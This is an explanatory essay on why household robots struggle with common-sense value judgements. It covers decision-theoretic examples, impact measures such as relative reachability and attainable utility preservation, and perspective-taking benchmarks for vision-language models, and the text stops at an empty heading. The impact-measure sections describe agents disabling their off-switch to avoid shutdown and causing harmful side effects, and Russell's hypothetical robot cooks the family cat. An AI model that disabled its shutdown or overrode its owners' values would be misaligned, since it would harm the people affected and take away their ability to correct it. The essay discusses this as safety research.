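# Why robots find common-sense physical judgements hard: modelling a person's perspective and values

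## What does a common-sense physical judgement require of a robot?

A common-sense physical judgement is a decision most people would make without reflection about how to handle everyday things, such as what to throw away, what to move aside, or what to carry level so that it does not spill. A robot that works in a home has to make such decisions all day. Some of the difficulty lies in seeing and gripping things, and the rest lies in knowing how much the people who live there care about each object, which no camera measures.

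Suppose a woman asks her robot to clear the table after a dinner with friends. There are five crumpled paper napkins on the table, and somebody has written a phone number on one of them. A person would set that napkin aside, perhaps by the door, and bin the other four. But the napkins are physically almost identical, so a robot that has correctly learned that used paper napkins are rubbish will throw out all five.

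To get the napkin right, the robot has to do four things:

1. Predict what its action will do. A napkin that goes into the bin on top of wet coffee grounds will be illegible by morning.
2. Work out what the woman sees and believes. She may not have noticed the number, or she may think that the napkin is already in her bag.
3. Estimate how much she values each outcome, the clear table as well as the lost number.
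4. Choose while it is still unsure about all of this.

A mistake in any one of them can lose the number. A robot may understand that the note is important and still put it on a pile that goes out with the recycling at seven.

### Physical and evaluative common sense

A robot needs physical common sense to predict that a glass sliding off the edge of a table will fall and break. It also needs evaluative common sense to judge whether the breakage matters. A jam jar on its way to the recycling and the last glass of a grandmother's set break in the same way, but losing the second matters more. The discussion below is about evaluative common sense and covers physics only where a value judgement depends on it.

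Engineers still have work to do on the physical side. eWeek's *Glimpse Into the Chaotic Mind of an AI-Powered Vacuum* describes an experiment in which language models controlled a vacuum robot that researchers asked to "pass the butter". The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed the task 40% of the time, against an average of 95% for human operators. Google has since released newer models. The 40% figure also reflects both physical and social common sense, since the researchers found that the robots struggled with social cues, such as waiting for confirmation, as well as with the errand.

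Many robots need no evaluative judgement. The Future of Life Institute's *Artificial Intelligence King Midas Problem* gives the example of the Roomba vacuum cleaner. Its designers know that the owner wants a clean floor, and they wrote a procedure that usually produces one. The Roomba only runs that procedure, so if a kitten leaves a mess on the carpet, the robot smears it across the living room. Designers can make nearly all the value judgements in advance for a task this narrow, but not for "clear the table", because anything might be on the table.

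Early research on common sense in AI dealt largely with how the world works. At the start of the 1960s, Yehoshua Bar-Hillel pointed out that machine translation needs everyday knowledge. John McCarthy listed conditions for crossing a river in a rowboat, such as having oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other. Such a list can always be extended, which researchers call the qualification problem. Others worked out formal theories of categories, time, action and change, and Johan de Kleer analysed an object on a roller coaster using the directions in which quantities change instead of exact numbers. Bell (1998) set a challenge problem in which a humanoid robot in an economy-class seat has to "eat" an airline meal while keeping its elbows close to its chest. Its tray is full of lidded containers, with a foil-sealed tub of water and a napkin in a cellophane envelope. The napkin poses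 only mechanical difficulties, and a program could solve the problem without knowing what any passenger cares about.

McCarthy's difficulty also applies to judgements about what people value, though. "Throw away used napkins" is a good rule unless the napkin has a phone number or a child's drawing on it, or is wrapped around a dental retainer that somebody took out before eating.

### Reward, value and preference

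A preference is a person's ranking of outcomes. The woman would rather have the number and a slightly untidy table than a clear table and no number. In *3 principles for creating safer AI* (2017), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, uses "values" in the same sense, to mean only "whatever it is that the human would prefer their life to be like".

To calculate with preferences, researchers summarise them in numbers. A reward function scores how good each state or action is in itself. A value function gives the total reward that one can expect from a state onward. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook on machines that learn by trial and error, draw the contrast in their opening chapter, *Introduction*. Rewards resemble pleasure and pain, while values resemble a more farsighted judgement of how pleased we are to be in a given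 situation. A state can have a low reward and a high value if states with high rewards regularly follow it. In symbols:

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t)\right], \qquad s_0 = s$$

Here *s* is the present state, *s<sub>t</sub>* the state after *t* steps, and *r(s<sub>t</sub>)* the reward in that state. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The symbol 𝔼 stands for an average over possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. Those probabilities depend partly on what people will do next, so a value function always includes a forecast of their behaviour.

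The napkin example needs only two time steps, tonight (*t* = 0) and tomorrow (*t* = 1), with γ = 0.9. A crumpled napkin has no value to the woman in itself, so its reward is 0. A completely clear table is worth 1 to her tonight and nothing more tomorrow. A call to the person who left the number is worth 10. She has an even chance of making the call if she still has the napkin, and cannot make it otherwise.

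- Keep the napkin: V = 0 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 10) = 4.5
- Bin the napkin: V = 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1

A robot that compared immediate rewards would bin the napkin, because binning it earns 1 and keeping it earns 0. A robot that compared values would keep it, because keeping it is worth 4.5 and binning it is worth 1. The same robot would bin the four blank napkins, because the chance of a call is zero and keeping one is therefore worth 0. The numbers are invented, but only their proportions matter, so doubling every reward would change none of these choices.

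*Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* uses "utility" for what operations researchers call the value function of a state, a term that has another meaning in economics. Its examples show how much a state's utility can differ from its immediate reward. In backgammon the reward is simple. It is zero until the game ends, and then a number between −192 and +192 that depends on the doubling cube and the manner of the win. The utility of a mid-game position is usually very complicated, because it averages over all future dice rolls. Similarly, for a person in her garden, the smell of a rose gives a small positive reward and a thorn a negative one, but the utility of being there at that moment may differ enormously depending on whether she is about to get married or begin a long prison sentence.

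The napkin example works like the garden example. Suppose the woman has already copied the number into her phone. She can now make the call whether or not the napkin survives, so keeping it is worth 4.5 and binning it is worth 1 + 4.5 = 5.5. Binning it is now the right action, even though neither her reward function nor the napkin has changed.

### What the person knows, and what the robot assumes

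The robot has to infer facts about the woman, such as whether the number is in her phone. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what another agent sees, believes and wants. People use it on an instruction like "clear everything" without noticing. If a guest wrote the number while the woman was in the kitchen, her instruction is no evidence that she wants it gone, because she does not know that it exists. If she wrote it herself and watched the napkin lie there all evening before giving the instruction, her instruction is stronger evidence. Even then, she may believe that she has already put the napkin in her bag.

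The robot also needs a prior, the set of probabilities it assigns before it has evidence about this particular person. AIhub's *TIDEE* (2023), an account of a tidying agent built on such priors, gives the example of a remote control on the living-room floor. The owner should not have to say that the remote goes somewhere like the coffee table. The agent should infer that from experience, since nobody wants to spell out every wish.

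The robot's decision about the napkin also depends on its priors. Let *q* be the robot's probability that the number matters to the woman in the way described above and is not yet in her phone. If either condition fails, keeping the napkin is worth 0. Keeping it is therefore worth 4.5*q* on average and binning it is worth 1, so the robot should keep it whenever *q* is above 1/4.5, or about 0.22. A one-in-four chance is enough, because wrongly binning the napkin loses 3.5 and wrongly keeping it loses only 1.

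The decision then depends heavily on how the robot sorts objects into classes before it assigns probabilities. If it treats used napkins as a single class, it may put *q* at one in a thousand and throw the napkin away. If it has a separate estimate for napkins with handwriting on them, *q* may well exceed the threshold, even though the robot has learned nothing new about the woman.

### The robot that cooks the cat

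Russell gives an example with higher stakes in his 2017 talk. A parent is late home from work, the children are hungry and the fridge is empty, so the domestic robot cooks the cat. The robot "hasn't quite learned the human value function properly" and misses that the cat's sentimental value outweighs its nutritional value. In the essay, Russell uses the same story to argue that one such incident would put the whole domestic robot industry out of business, which gives manufacturers a strong reason to work on human values long before anybody builds a superintelligent machine.

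The robot in the story is right about the physics, since a cooked cat would feed the children, and right that they are hungry. Its mistake is about what the family values, and it acts as if it were certain. Northeastern University's *Building a better robot (that won't feed you the cat)*, a report on one of Russell's lectures, describes the robot he would prefer, which sees the empty fridge and the cat and phones the mother to ask. That robot doesn't need the right value function, as long as it doubts its own enough to make the call worthwhile.

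Critics have found the example silly. Reviewing Russell's book *Human Compatible* in *Nature* in 2019, David Leslie wrote that he struggled to identify any intelligence in machines of this sort. Melanie Mitchell argued in *The New York Times* that general intelligence cannot exist without common sense, values and social judgement. This is a fair complaint about a supposed superintelligence that doesn't understand pets, but it is weaker when applied to household robots. A robot may cook competently long before it is generally intelligent, so somebody still has to supply the common sense Mitchell has in mind.

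The cat is also an easy case in one respect, because almost every family with a cat would give the same answer. A robot with decent general knowledge of families and pets would get it right without knowing anything about this family. The napkin is less dramatic but harder, because the answer depends on this woman and on what happened this evening.

### Moravec's paradox

Common-sense physical judgements take people no effort but are hard for engineers to reproduce in robots. The roboticist Hans Moravec described the general pattern in *Mind Children* (1988), observing that it is comparatively easy to bring computers to an adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, and difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This is Moravec's paradox. The usual explanation is that evolution has refined seeing and moving over millions of years, whereas abstract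 reasoning is recent, so it feels hard to us but is fairly simple to mechanise. Moravec had already complained about the practical difficulties in *Robots That Rove* (1985), where he described a mobile robot as free to search the world for "just the combination that will mess up your plan".

Moravec's paradox, as he stated it, is about perception and movement. Something similar may hold for judgements of value, because people are poor at describing what they do without effort, and they value everyday objects without effort. Russell argues that a person can't simply program her reward function into a robot, because she knows it only in the sense that she acts as if she did. Similarly, everybody hears the difference between "cat" and "cut", but hardly anybody could write down the acoustic rule that separates them.

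So the woman cannot give her robot a list, because it would never have occurred to her to mention napkins beforehand, even though she would recognise the napkin at a glance. She could instead tell the robot to change as little as possible, or to do nothing that it cannot undo. Armstrong (2019), in *Reversible changes*, uses a bucket of water to argue that such an instruction depends on human preferences as well as physics.

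## Can physics alone tell a robot which changes matter?

In Armstrong's thought experiment, a robot's quickest route to its destination is through a shallow pool. A bucket of water stands at the front of the pool. Its water has a slightly different balance of salts from the pool's, perhaps because of how the water mixed when somebody drew it. If the robot runs straight through, it will kick the bucket into the pool. Is that reversible?

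Whether a robot can undo kicking a bucket of water into a pool depends on what people care about, even though the kick is the same physical event in every case. If people care only about roughly how much water the bucket holds, the robot can dip the bucket into the pool and draw out the same amount. If they care about the exact balance of salts, restoring it will take a lot of difficult work. If they care about the original molecules, nobody will ever get them back.

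Armstrong gives three cases. The bucket may hold ordinary water, water whose salts somebody has carefully balanced for an industrial purpose, or water from the last bath that a widow's adored husband took before he died. The robot can kick the first bucket but should leave the other two alone.

In the literal sense, nearly everything we do is irreversible. Pouring a glass of water from a jug and tipping it back will never restore the original arrangement of molecules. We call an action reversible when we can return to a state similar enough that we don't care about the difference, so whether an action counts as reversible depends on what we care about.

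Armstrong added a note to his post to rule out having the robot go round the bucket whenever it is in doubt. For any action, one can think of some goal that the action would permanently damage, so a robot that avoided all such actions would never act. The robot has to kick the bucket in some circumstances, namely when nobody cares about the water and the shortcut is valuable, and both of those conditions are human value judgements.

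The dinner table poses the same problem, because the napkin with the phone number differs from the other four only by a little ink.

### Vases and omelettes

Armstrong was criticising research on impact measures, formulas that penalise a robot for changing the world beyond its task. In the usual example, a designer rewards a robot for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in the way. The reward depends only on the box, so the robot will probably knock the vase over. The designer could add a penalty for broken vases, but would then need others for scratched floors and trampled toys, and could never finish the list. Researchers therefore looked for one general penalty that would cover all such damage.

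Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, pair the vase with an omelette. The robot can reach the other side of the room without breaking the vase if it takes a little longer, but it can't make an omelette without breaking eggs. Both breakages are irreversible, so a flat ban on irreversible actions would also ban omelettes, however much somebody wanted one. Krakovna and her colleagues at DeepMind instead subtract a penalty from the reward:

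$$r(s_t, a_t) - \lambda\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

Here *r* is the reward for the task and *a<sub>t</sub>* is the robot's action. The function *d* measures how far the new state deviates from a baseline state *s′*, and the weight λ (β in the paper) sets how heavily that deviation is penalised. The penalty for breaking the vase outweighs the value of the time the robot saves by walking through it, but the omelette is worth more than the penalty for breaking the eggs.

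The most literal choice for *d* would be purely physical, such as the total distance that all particles have moved. In *Worrying about the Vase*, TurnTrout (the forum name of Alexander Turner, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University) objects that random events all over the universe would dominate this total, and that the robot would be penalised as much for saving a falling vase as for breaking one. At the time, he proposed giving the robot a whitelist of permitted changes to objects and penalising it for all others. In 100 randomly generated grid worlds, an agent with a whitelist broke nothing, while an ordinary learning agent broke more than 80 vases.

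However, TurnTrout conceded that the whitelist could not capture information. A robot could pass a powerful magnet over a hard drive without penalty, because the drive would still be a drive. The whitelist would also miss a smudged phone number, because the napkin it was written on would still be a napkin.

### Relative reachability

Krakovna's measure is about what the robot could still bring about. Its first ingredient is the reachability of one state *y* from another state *x*:

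$$R(x; y) = \max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

*N<sub>π</sub>* is the number of steps the robot needs to get from *x* to *y* under plan π, and γ<sub>r</sub> is a discount factor of at most 1. The robot's current state scores 1, a distant state scores less, and an unreachable one scores 0. If γ<sub>r</sub> = 1, distance doesn't matter, and the formula gives the robot's best chance of ever reaching *y*.

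The penalty is then the average loss of reachability over all states:

$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\left(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\right)$$

To compute it, the robot takes each possible state *s* of its world and compares how easily it could reach *s* from the baseline with how easily it can reach *s* from its current state. It adds up the losses in reachability, ignores the gains, and divides by the number of states.

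Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with two vases that the robot can break but not mend. The four possible states are both vases intact, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. With both intact, the robot can reach all four states. After breaking one vase it can reach only two, so with γ<sub>r</sub> = 1 the penalty is 1/2. After breaking both it can reach only one, and the penalty is 3/4. A cruder penalty, based only on whether the robot can return to the baseline, is 1 in both cases, so once the robot has broken one vase, the penalty gives it no reason to avoid breaking more.

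The choice of baseline matters as much as the formula. In one of the paper's grid worlds, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. If the baseline is the world's starting state, the robot takes the sushi off the belt, because the customer eating it would change that state. In another grid world, the robot earns a reward for saving a vase from falling off the end of a belt. If the baseline is the state the world would be in had the robot never acted, the robot saves the vase, collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken without the robot.

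The remedy is to compare each action only with doing nothing at that step, and to follow the consequences of both forward in time. With this stepwise baseline, relative reachability did well in both worlds and in a third, where the robot had to avoid getting a box permanently stuck in a corner.

Two details of this work bear on Armstrong's claim. First, the researchers tried eight values of the penalty weight, λ, for each world and kept the one that scored best on a performance measure representing the designer's true preferences. The agent never observed that measure, but the choice of λ still introduced some information about those preferences. Second, doing nothing isn't always harmless. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road. The car would crash if the agent did nothing, so the agent incurs no penalty for spilling coffee in it. They suggest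 "following the road" as a better baseline, but somebody has to know that this is normal for a car.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace states with goals. The designer gives the robot a set of auxiliary reward functions in addition to its task. For each of these, the robot learns *Q<sub>i</sub>*(*s*, *a*), the total reward it could expect on goal *i* if it took action *a* now and pursued that goal as well as possible afterwards. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, the method, known as AUP, uses these formulas:

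$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_i \left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|, \qquad \text{Scale}(s) = \sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)$$

$$r_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\text{Scale}(s)}$$

The idea is that damage tends to get in the way of many goals at once. A broken vase interferes with every goal that involves the vase, and spilt paint interferes with every goal that requires a clean floor. If the robot keeps its ability to pursue many goals, it will probably keep its ability to pursue the right one, even though nobody has told it which one. The designers can then correct its reward function before it has done lasting damage.

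The vertical bars mean that the penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses. This is meant to keep the robot correctable. A robot about to be shut down could disable its off-switch and so increase its ability to achieve almost anything, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains can also hinder changes that people want.

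The auxiliary goals in the experiments were random numbers attached to states, 30 sets of them by default. Turner and colleagues tested the method in five grid worlds, each with one side effect to avoid:

| What the agent should avoid | AUP | Relative reachability | Ordinary learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner for good | passed | passed | failed |
| Bumping into a person | passed | passed | failed |
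| Disabling its off-switch | passed | failed | failed |
| Saving a vase, then putting it back on the belt | passed | failed | passed |
| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | passed | passed | passed |

Turner and colleagues attributed the two failures of relative reachability to its baseline and to its penalising only losses, and expected it to pass all five tests with their design choices. More surprisingly, as few as five random goals were enough. Random goals contain no information about human preferences, so this is the best experimental evidence against Armstrong. But the agent in each grid world could affect almost nothing except a crate, a person or a switch, so nearly any goal would depend on it, and no world included a case like the bucket, where the salt might or might not matter.

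### SafeLife and after

SafeLife is a much harder test than the grid worlds above, with billions of states instead of dozens. It is built on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. An agent earns rewards for tasks such as building grey cells in marked areas, but it can wreck patterns of green cells just by walking near them. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), the paper that introduced it, says that relative reachability and AUP would both need further research before anyone could apply them to large, changing environments.

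In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) reduced side effects using AUP with a single auxiliary goal. Their agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps. A neural network learned to compress what the agent saw into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. In an easy building task, the AUP agent caused 27.8% of the side effects of the same learning algorithm without a penalty. In a task where new cells kept appearing at random, it caused 39% of the side effects and earned 111% of the reward. It did less well in the other two tasks, causing about three quarters of the side effects in one, and 63% in the other while earning less reward. When the researchers raised λ, the weight on the penalty, far enough, the agent stopped moving.

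They also tried the simplest instruction, to change as little as possible, by penalising any difference from the initial state. This often caused less damage than AUP when nothing moved unless the agent moved it. But when cells appeared by themselves, the agent wandered erratically and usually earned no reward.

These are good results for a penalty that uses no information about people. But the score counts only damage to green cells, because SafeLife's designers decided those cells were worth protecting. AUP did well to the extent that its random goal happened to lead it to protect those cells.

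I have found no sign in later work that impact measures of this kind have reached the kitchen.

 

*AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) still describes them as limited to relatively simple environments such as grid worlds. The main obstacle it names is that the formulas need states the agent can observe, and nobody can fully observe an open-ended environment. In a home, for example, the robot can't see what is in the woman's handbag.

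### The bucket in numbers

A small calculation shows where preferences enter the formula. Give the robot three auxiliary goals: to have the right volume of water in the bucket, the right balance of salts, and the original molecules. If it does nothing, it can achieve each of them fully, which counts as 1. The values after the kick are invented, but they follow Armstrong's description:

| Auxiliary goal | Do nothing | Kick the bucket | Change |
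|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Salt balance | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Molecules | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The changes add up to 1.65 and the scale is 3, so the penalty is 1.65/3 = 0.55. If the shortcut is worth 0.5 and λ = 1, kicking the bucket scores 0.5 − 0.55 = −0.05, so the robot goes round. If the designer had listed only the volume, the penalty would be 0.05 and the kick would score 0.45, so the robot would run straight through, even though the water, the pool and the kick are the same.

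A list with volume and salt but no molecules gives a penalty of 0.65/2 = 0.325. The kick then scores 0.175, so the robot ruins the industrial mixture even though salt is on its list. Averaging in the volume goal weakens the effect of the salt goal. The result also depends on the weight λ. With λ = 0.67, the default in Turner's grid worlds, the penalty for the full list of three is only about 0.37, and the robot kicks the bucket whichever of these lists it has.

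Relative reachability has the same difficulty. In a large world the robot can almost never return to exactly the same state, so Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving partial credit for similar ones. The credit for a state at distance δ from the target is e<sup>−δ</sup>, which is 1 for a perfect match and close to 0 for a poor one. A refilled bucket is a perfect match if δ depends only on volume, but never if δ depends on which molecules are in the bucket. Both distances are physically valid, so the designer has to choose between them.

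### The replies

Turner replied under Armstrong's post that this was the wrong framing. He said AUP is meant to stop an agent from catastrophically taking away people's power, so that they can still get the agent to do what they want. It was never meant to work out what people would regard as unchanged, and it "doesn't care much at all about literal reversibility". He expected that kicking the bucket would disturb most auxiliary goals, so the robot would walk round it, and he saw no real risk in that. Armstrong agreed about this particular pool, but argued that a robot sometimes has to kick the bucket, or do something equivalent, and that one that never does so can't do anything.

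Michael Cohen argued that most goals don't depend on the exact atoms. For most purposes, a new bucket with the same salts is as good as the old one, so the penalty for the kick roughly reflects the resources needed to recreate the mixture. AUP should therefore protect expensive mixtures more than cheap ones, without any information about human preferences. This seems right, and it might well save the industrial mixture if many goals depend on it. But it makes things worse for the widow. Suppose that 99 goals out of 100 concern volume and one concerns molecules. The average penalty is (99 × 0.05 + 1)/100, or about 0.06, which is too small to stop the robot from kicking her bucket. Averaging over many goals keeps the robot able to act, but only by giving little weight to unusual attachments like hers.

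Donald Hobson suggested that the robot look further ahead. If the water is going into a nuclear reactor that will explode unless the salts are right, a small difference in the bucket would have an enormous physical effect later, and a robot could detect that without consulting anybody. He proposed, among other things, that the robot should not knowingly affect large amounts of energy. Armstrong answered that human ideas of "similar enough" don't follow physical ones. If any liquid will do, purple-tinted alcohol is an acceptable replacement, but if the water is bath water from a widow's late husband, no replacement is acceptable. Hobson's rule would protect the reactor but not the bath water, because the widow's grief involves hardly any energy.

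Krakovna thought the talk of molecules distracted from Armstrong's real objection. She put it more precisely, saying that an impact measure without information about human preferences cannot distinguish a bucket whose water is valuable to somebody from one whose water isn't. Armstrong called this an excellent summary. Turner also found it cogent but said there was a deeper disagreement about what needs doing.

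She then described two ways for the designer to supply the information. One is to set λ according to how much the task matters, so that a robot on its way to put out a fire at the far end of the pool has a low λ and may kick the bucket. The other is to give some goals or states more weight than others. If all the weight in the example above goes on whichever goal matters to the owner, the penalty is 0.05 for plain water, 0.6 for the industrial mixture and 1 for the bath water. With a shortcut worth 0.5, the robot correctly kicks the first bucket and avoids the other two.

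Krakovna added that people need not supply these weights by hand, because a robot could infer some of them from the state in which people have left things. She did not object to an impact measure that uses human preferences, as long as it needs less information about them than learning human values in general would. Armstrong replied that, in that case, they fully agreed. He claims that low impact requires "some but not all of human preferences". Some are needed to handle cases like the bucket, but the full set is not, because people with very different values can still agree on what counts as low impact.

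Several later methods bring in outside judgements. In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), a robot learns from people which side effects matter and how severe they are. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) keep the form of Turner's penalty but replace the auxiliary goals with scores from a group of evaluators. They raise or lower λ according to how often something undesirable happens. They tested this on software and text-based games, so the results are limited evidence of how a robot would fare in a home. Somebody must also still decide what counts as undesirable.

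### How much preference information is enough?

Armstrong's narrow claim is correct. A formula whose only inputs are the bucket, the pool and the kick must return the same number in all three of his cases. The right action differs between the cases, so no such formula can be right every time.

Physics alone is not enough, even though the widow's brain is physical too. A complete physical description of the world would include her memories, and a formula with access to them could tell the three buckets apart. But the formula would have to give the patterns in her brain far more weight than countless other physical differences, and the only reason to do that is that we care about what she wants.

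The argument is weaker against Turner's aim, which is only to prevent catastrophes. Hardly anybody wants a robot to flood the town or seize the power station, so a measure with that aim may need very little information about preferences. Armstrong's point about never acting counts against an absolute rule, but not against a penalty that the robot weighs against its reward. Turner's agents mostly finished their tasks, and the SafeLife agent froze only when the penalty was very heavy.

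In a home, a general penalty may well protect the vases, because most people don't want their vases broken. It helps much less with things that matter to only one person. A robot can walk round a bucket in a few seconds, but it has to move things to clear a table. To decide what to do with each napkin, it must consider what the woman has seen this evening and what she believes.

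## Can machines see a scene as another person sees it?

Suppose the woman is sitting across the table from the robot when she tells it to clear everything. The robot can read the phone number on the napkin, but a fruit bowl hides the napkin from her. If the robot assumes she sees what it sees, it will take her instruction as permission to throw the number away.

Psychologists distinguish two levels of the perspective-taking that the robot needs here. Level 1 means judging whether another person can see a thing, and Level 2 means judging how it looks to her or where it lies from her position. Children manage Level 1 before Level 2. *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models* (Prunty, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that adults make Level 1 judgements quickly and spontaneously, by following a line of sight. Level 2 takes effort, because we have to suppress our own view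 and mentally rotate the scene to fit the other person's.

### The geometry

For a robot that knows where everything is, Level 1 is simple. Let *e* be the position of the woman's eyes and *p* a point on the napkin. The points between them are

$$x(t) = e + t\,(p - e), \qquad 0 < t < 1$$

She can see *p* if it lies within her field of view and none of these points falls inside an opaque object. Here some of them fall inside the fruit bowl, so she can't.

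For Level 2, the robot has to describe the scene again from where she sits. Let *x* be a thing's distance to the robot's right and *y* its distance ahead. If the woman sits at (*a*, *b*) and her heading differs from the robot's by an angle θ, measured anticlockwise, then for her the thing is at

$$x' = (x-a)\cos\theta + (y-b)\sin\theta, \qquad y' = -(x-a)\sin\theta + (y-b)\cos\theta$$

The napkin is half a metre to the robot's left and one metre ahead, at (−0.5, 1). The woman sits two metres ahead, at (0, 2), and faces the robot, so θ = 180°. The formulas give (0.5, 1), so the napkin is half a metre to her right. A guest at the end of the table sits at (−1.5, 1) and faces towards the robot's right, so θ = −90°. The napkin is straight ahead of him, at (0, 1). A robot that had learned only to swap left and right would describe the woman's view correctly and the guest's wrongly.

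How writing looks also depends on the viewpoint. A 6 looks like a 9 from the other side of the table, so a robot copying down a phone number could get it wrong.

### Egocentric errors in people

People make an egocentric error when they answer from their own view a question about someone else's. The usual test is the Director Task, which Boaz Keysar and colleagues described in 2000. A participant and a "director" sit on opposite sides of a grid of slots, some of which have backs that block the director's view. The participant learns from the set-up that the game involves only objects visible from both sides. The director then asks for "the small candle" when the smallest candle is in a blocked slot. He must mean the smallest one he can see, so a participant who reaches for the hidden candle has made an egocentric error.

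Adults make this error too. *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2004 experiment in which 24% of adults' reaches were egocentric, compared with 52% for children of about six. So a robot that never made the error would do better than most of the people it worked for.

### Robots with a second set of beliefs

Roboticists were building perspective-taking into machines by hand twenty years ago. In 2005 Gregory Trafton and colleagues at the US Naval Research Laboratory described a robot that simulated a scene from the position of the person speaking to it. If the robot could see two cones but the speaker could see only one, and she asked it to go to the cone, it could conclude that she meant the one she could see. Around the same time, Cynthia Breazeal's group at MIT built a robot, Leonardo, that kept a separate record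 of a person's beliefs. Leonardo worked out geometrically which events the person could see and updated the record only with those. If somebody moved an object behind her back, Leonardo updated its own belief about the object but not its record of hers.

This design suits the napkin example well, because the robot's own store would contain the phone number and the woman's would not. But engineers have to supply an accurate three-dimensional model of the room and decide in advance which facts to track. A vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, doesn't need that room model or those decisions. However, it may not compute lines of sight, so researchers have to test whether its answers match what a person in that position could see.

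### Viewpoints at an angle

Prunty and colleagues tested four OpenAI models on the Rotating Figure Task. Each image shows a room from above, with a person standing near a symbol on the floor, such as a 6 that would look like a 9 from the other side. They varied the direction the person faced through a full circle, in about 15,000 images. They also drew an arrow to show the person's line of sight, because the models had struggled in a pilot to tell which way the person was facing.

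Level 1 questions asked whether the person could see the symbol, or whether it was in front of or behind them. The reasoning model o4-mini got about 98% of these right when the person faced nearly the same way as the viewer or nearly the opposite way, and a little over 80% at angles in between. Another reasoning model, o3, got between 74% and 79% right at every angle.

In the hardest Level 2 questions, two symbols lay on the floor and the model had to say, for example, which one the person saw on their left. This required working out both where a symbol lay and how it looked to the person. When the person faced roughly the same way as the viewer, all four models answered 75% to 80% of these questions correctly. When the person faced nearly the opposite way, o3 and o4-mini fell to around 30%, about what guessing would give. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini fell to 2%, well below chance, so they were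 probably answering from the viewer's position instead of the person's.

On the simpler question of how a single symbol looks to the person, the two reasoning models did better when the viewpoints were the same or opposite than when they were at an angle. This suggests a shortcut, such as turning everything upside down when the figure faces the viewer. In an earlier study, prompting GPT-4o to reason step by step helped only when the viewpoints were opposite (180°), which also suggests a shortcut. People stay accurate at every angle, though they take longer as it grows. A robot that used this shortcut would do well with the woman opposite but badly with the guest at the end of the table.

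The same researchers built a Director Task with a four-by-four grid, in which the director might ask for the rightmost item "from my point of view". The spatial failures appeared specifically when the director used left or right from his own side. Accuracy was lower with pictures than with a version drawn in text characters, but the pattern was similar in both, so difficulty interpreting images cannot be the whole explanation.

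All four models are now old. OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini in spring 2025 and has since moved on to GPT-6. The results are good evidence of what failed rotation looks like, but much weaker evidence of what a robot could do today.

### The monkey behind the card

The most dramatic figures come from FlipSet, a Level 2 test. Wang, Li and colleagues gave it to 103 publicly available models in *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2026). Each picture shows a card with a few printed characters, such as "81", and a plush monkey on the far side of it. The model has to choose which of four options the monkey sees. For "81", the keyed answer is "18" and the egocentric answer is "81". The other two options are "78", which resembles the keyed answer, and "87". Each of the 28 cards appears with its options in 12 different orders.

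The models averaged 8.96%, where guessing would give 25%, and the best of them reached 33.9%. The egocentric option made up 75.88% of all answers. (The abstract calls this a share of errors, which would in fact be about 83%.)

However, the answer key does not match the described scene. According to the description, the card stands upright on the floor, with its front to the camera and its back to the monkey. From behind, the monkey would see blank paper or, if the ink shows through, an upright mirror image of the characters. The keyed answers are instead the strings rotated by 180° in the plane of the card, which is what the monkey would see if the card were lying flat between it and the camera.

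With "81" the difference hardly matters, because rotating and mirroring both give something like "18". It does matter with letters, since the mirror image of "q" is "p" but the keyed answer is "b". The model DeepSeek-VL-7B-Chat answered "p" and explained that the monkey was looking from the opposite side. The researchers marked this wrong, though it is the better answer for an upright card. For "nod" the keyed answer is "pou", while the mirror image would look roughly like "bon", which was not an option.

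A model might also treat the card as having the same text on both sides, since the question implies that the monkey sees something. In that case the egocentric option is correct, so we can't tell how many of the egocentric answers were errors.

Wang and colleagues also ran control tests on 24 of the models and concluded that the models had the component skills but could not combine them. The models recognised that the monkey's view differed from their own 90.4% of the time, but scored 26.1% when they only had to rotate the string and 10.3% on the full task. Since 26.1% is barely above chance, most of these models seem to have lacked one of the components. A few could rotate moderately well and still did worse with the monkey. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, for example, dropped from 50.5% to 33.9%. The answer key may also explain some of this drop, because a 180° turn is right for the rotation question but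 wrong for a card seen from behind.

### Do models know a perspective but fail to use it?

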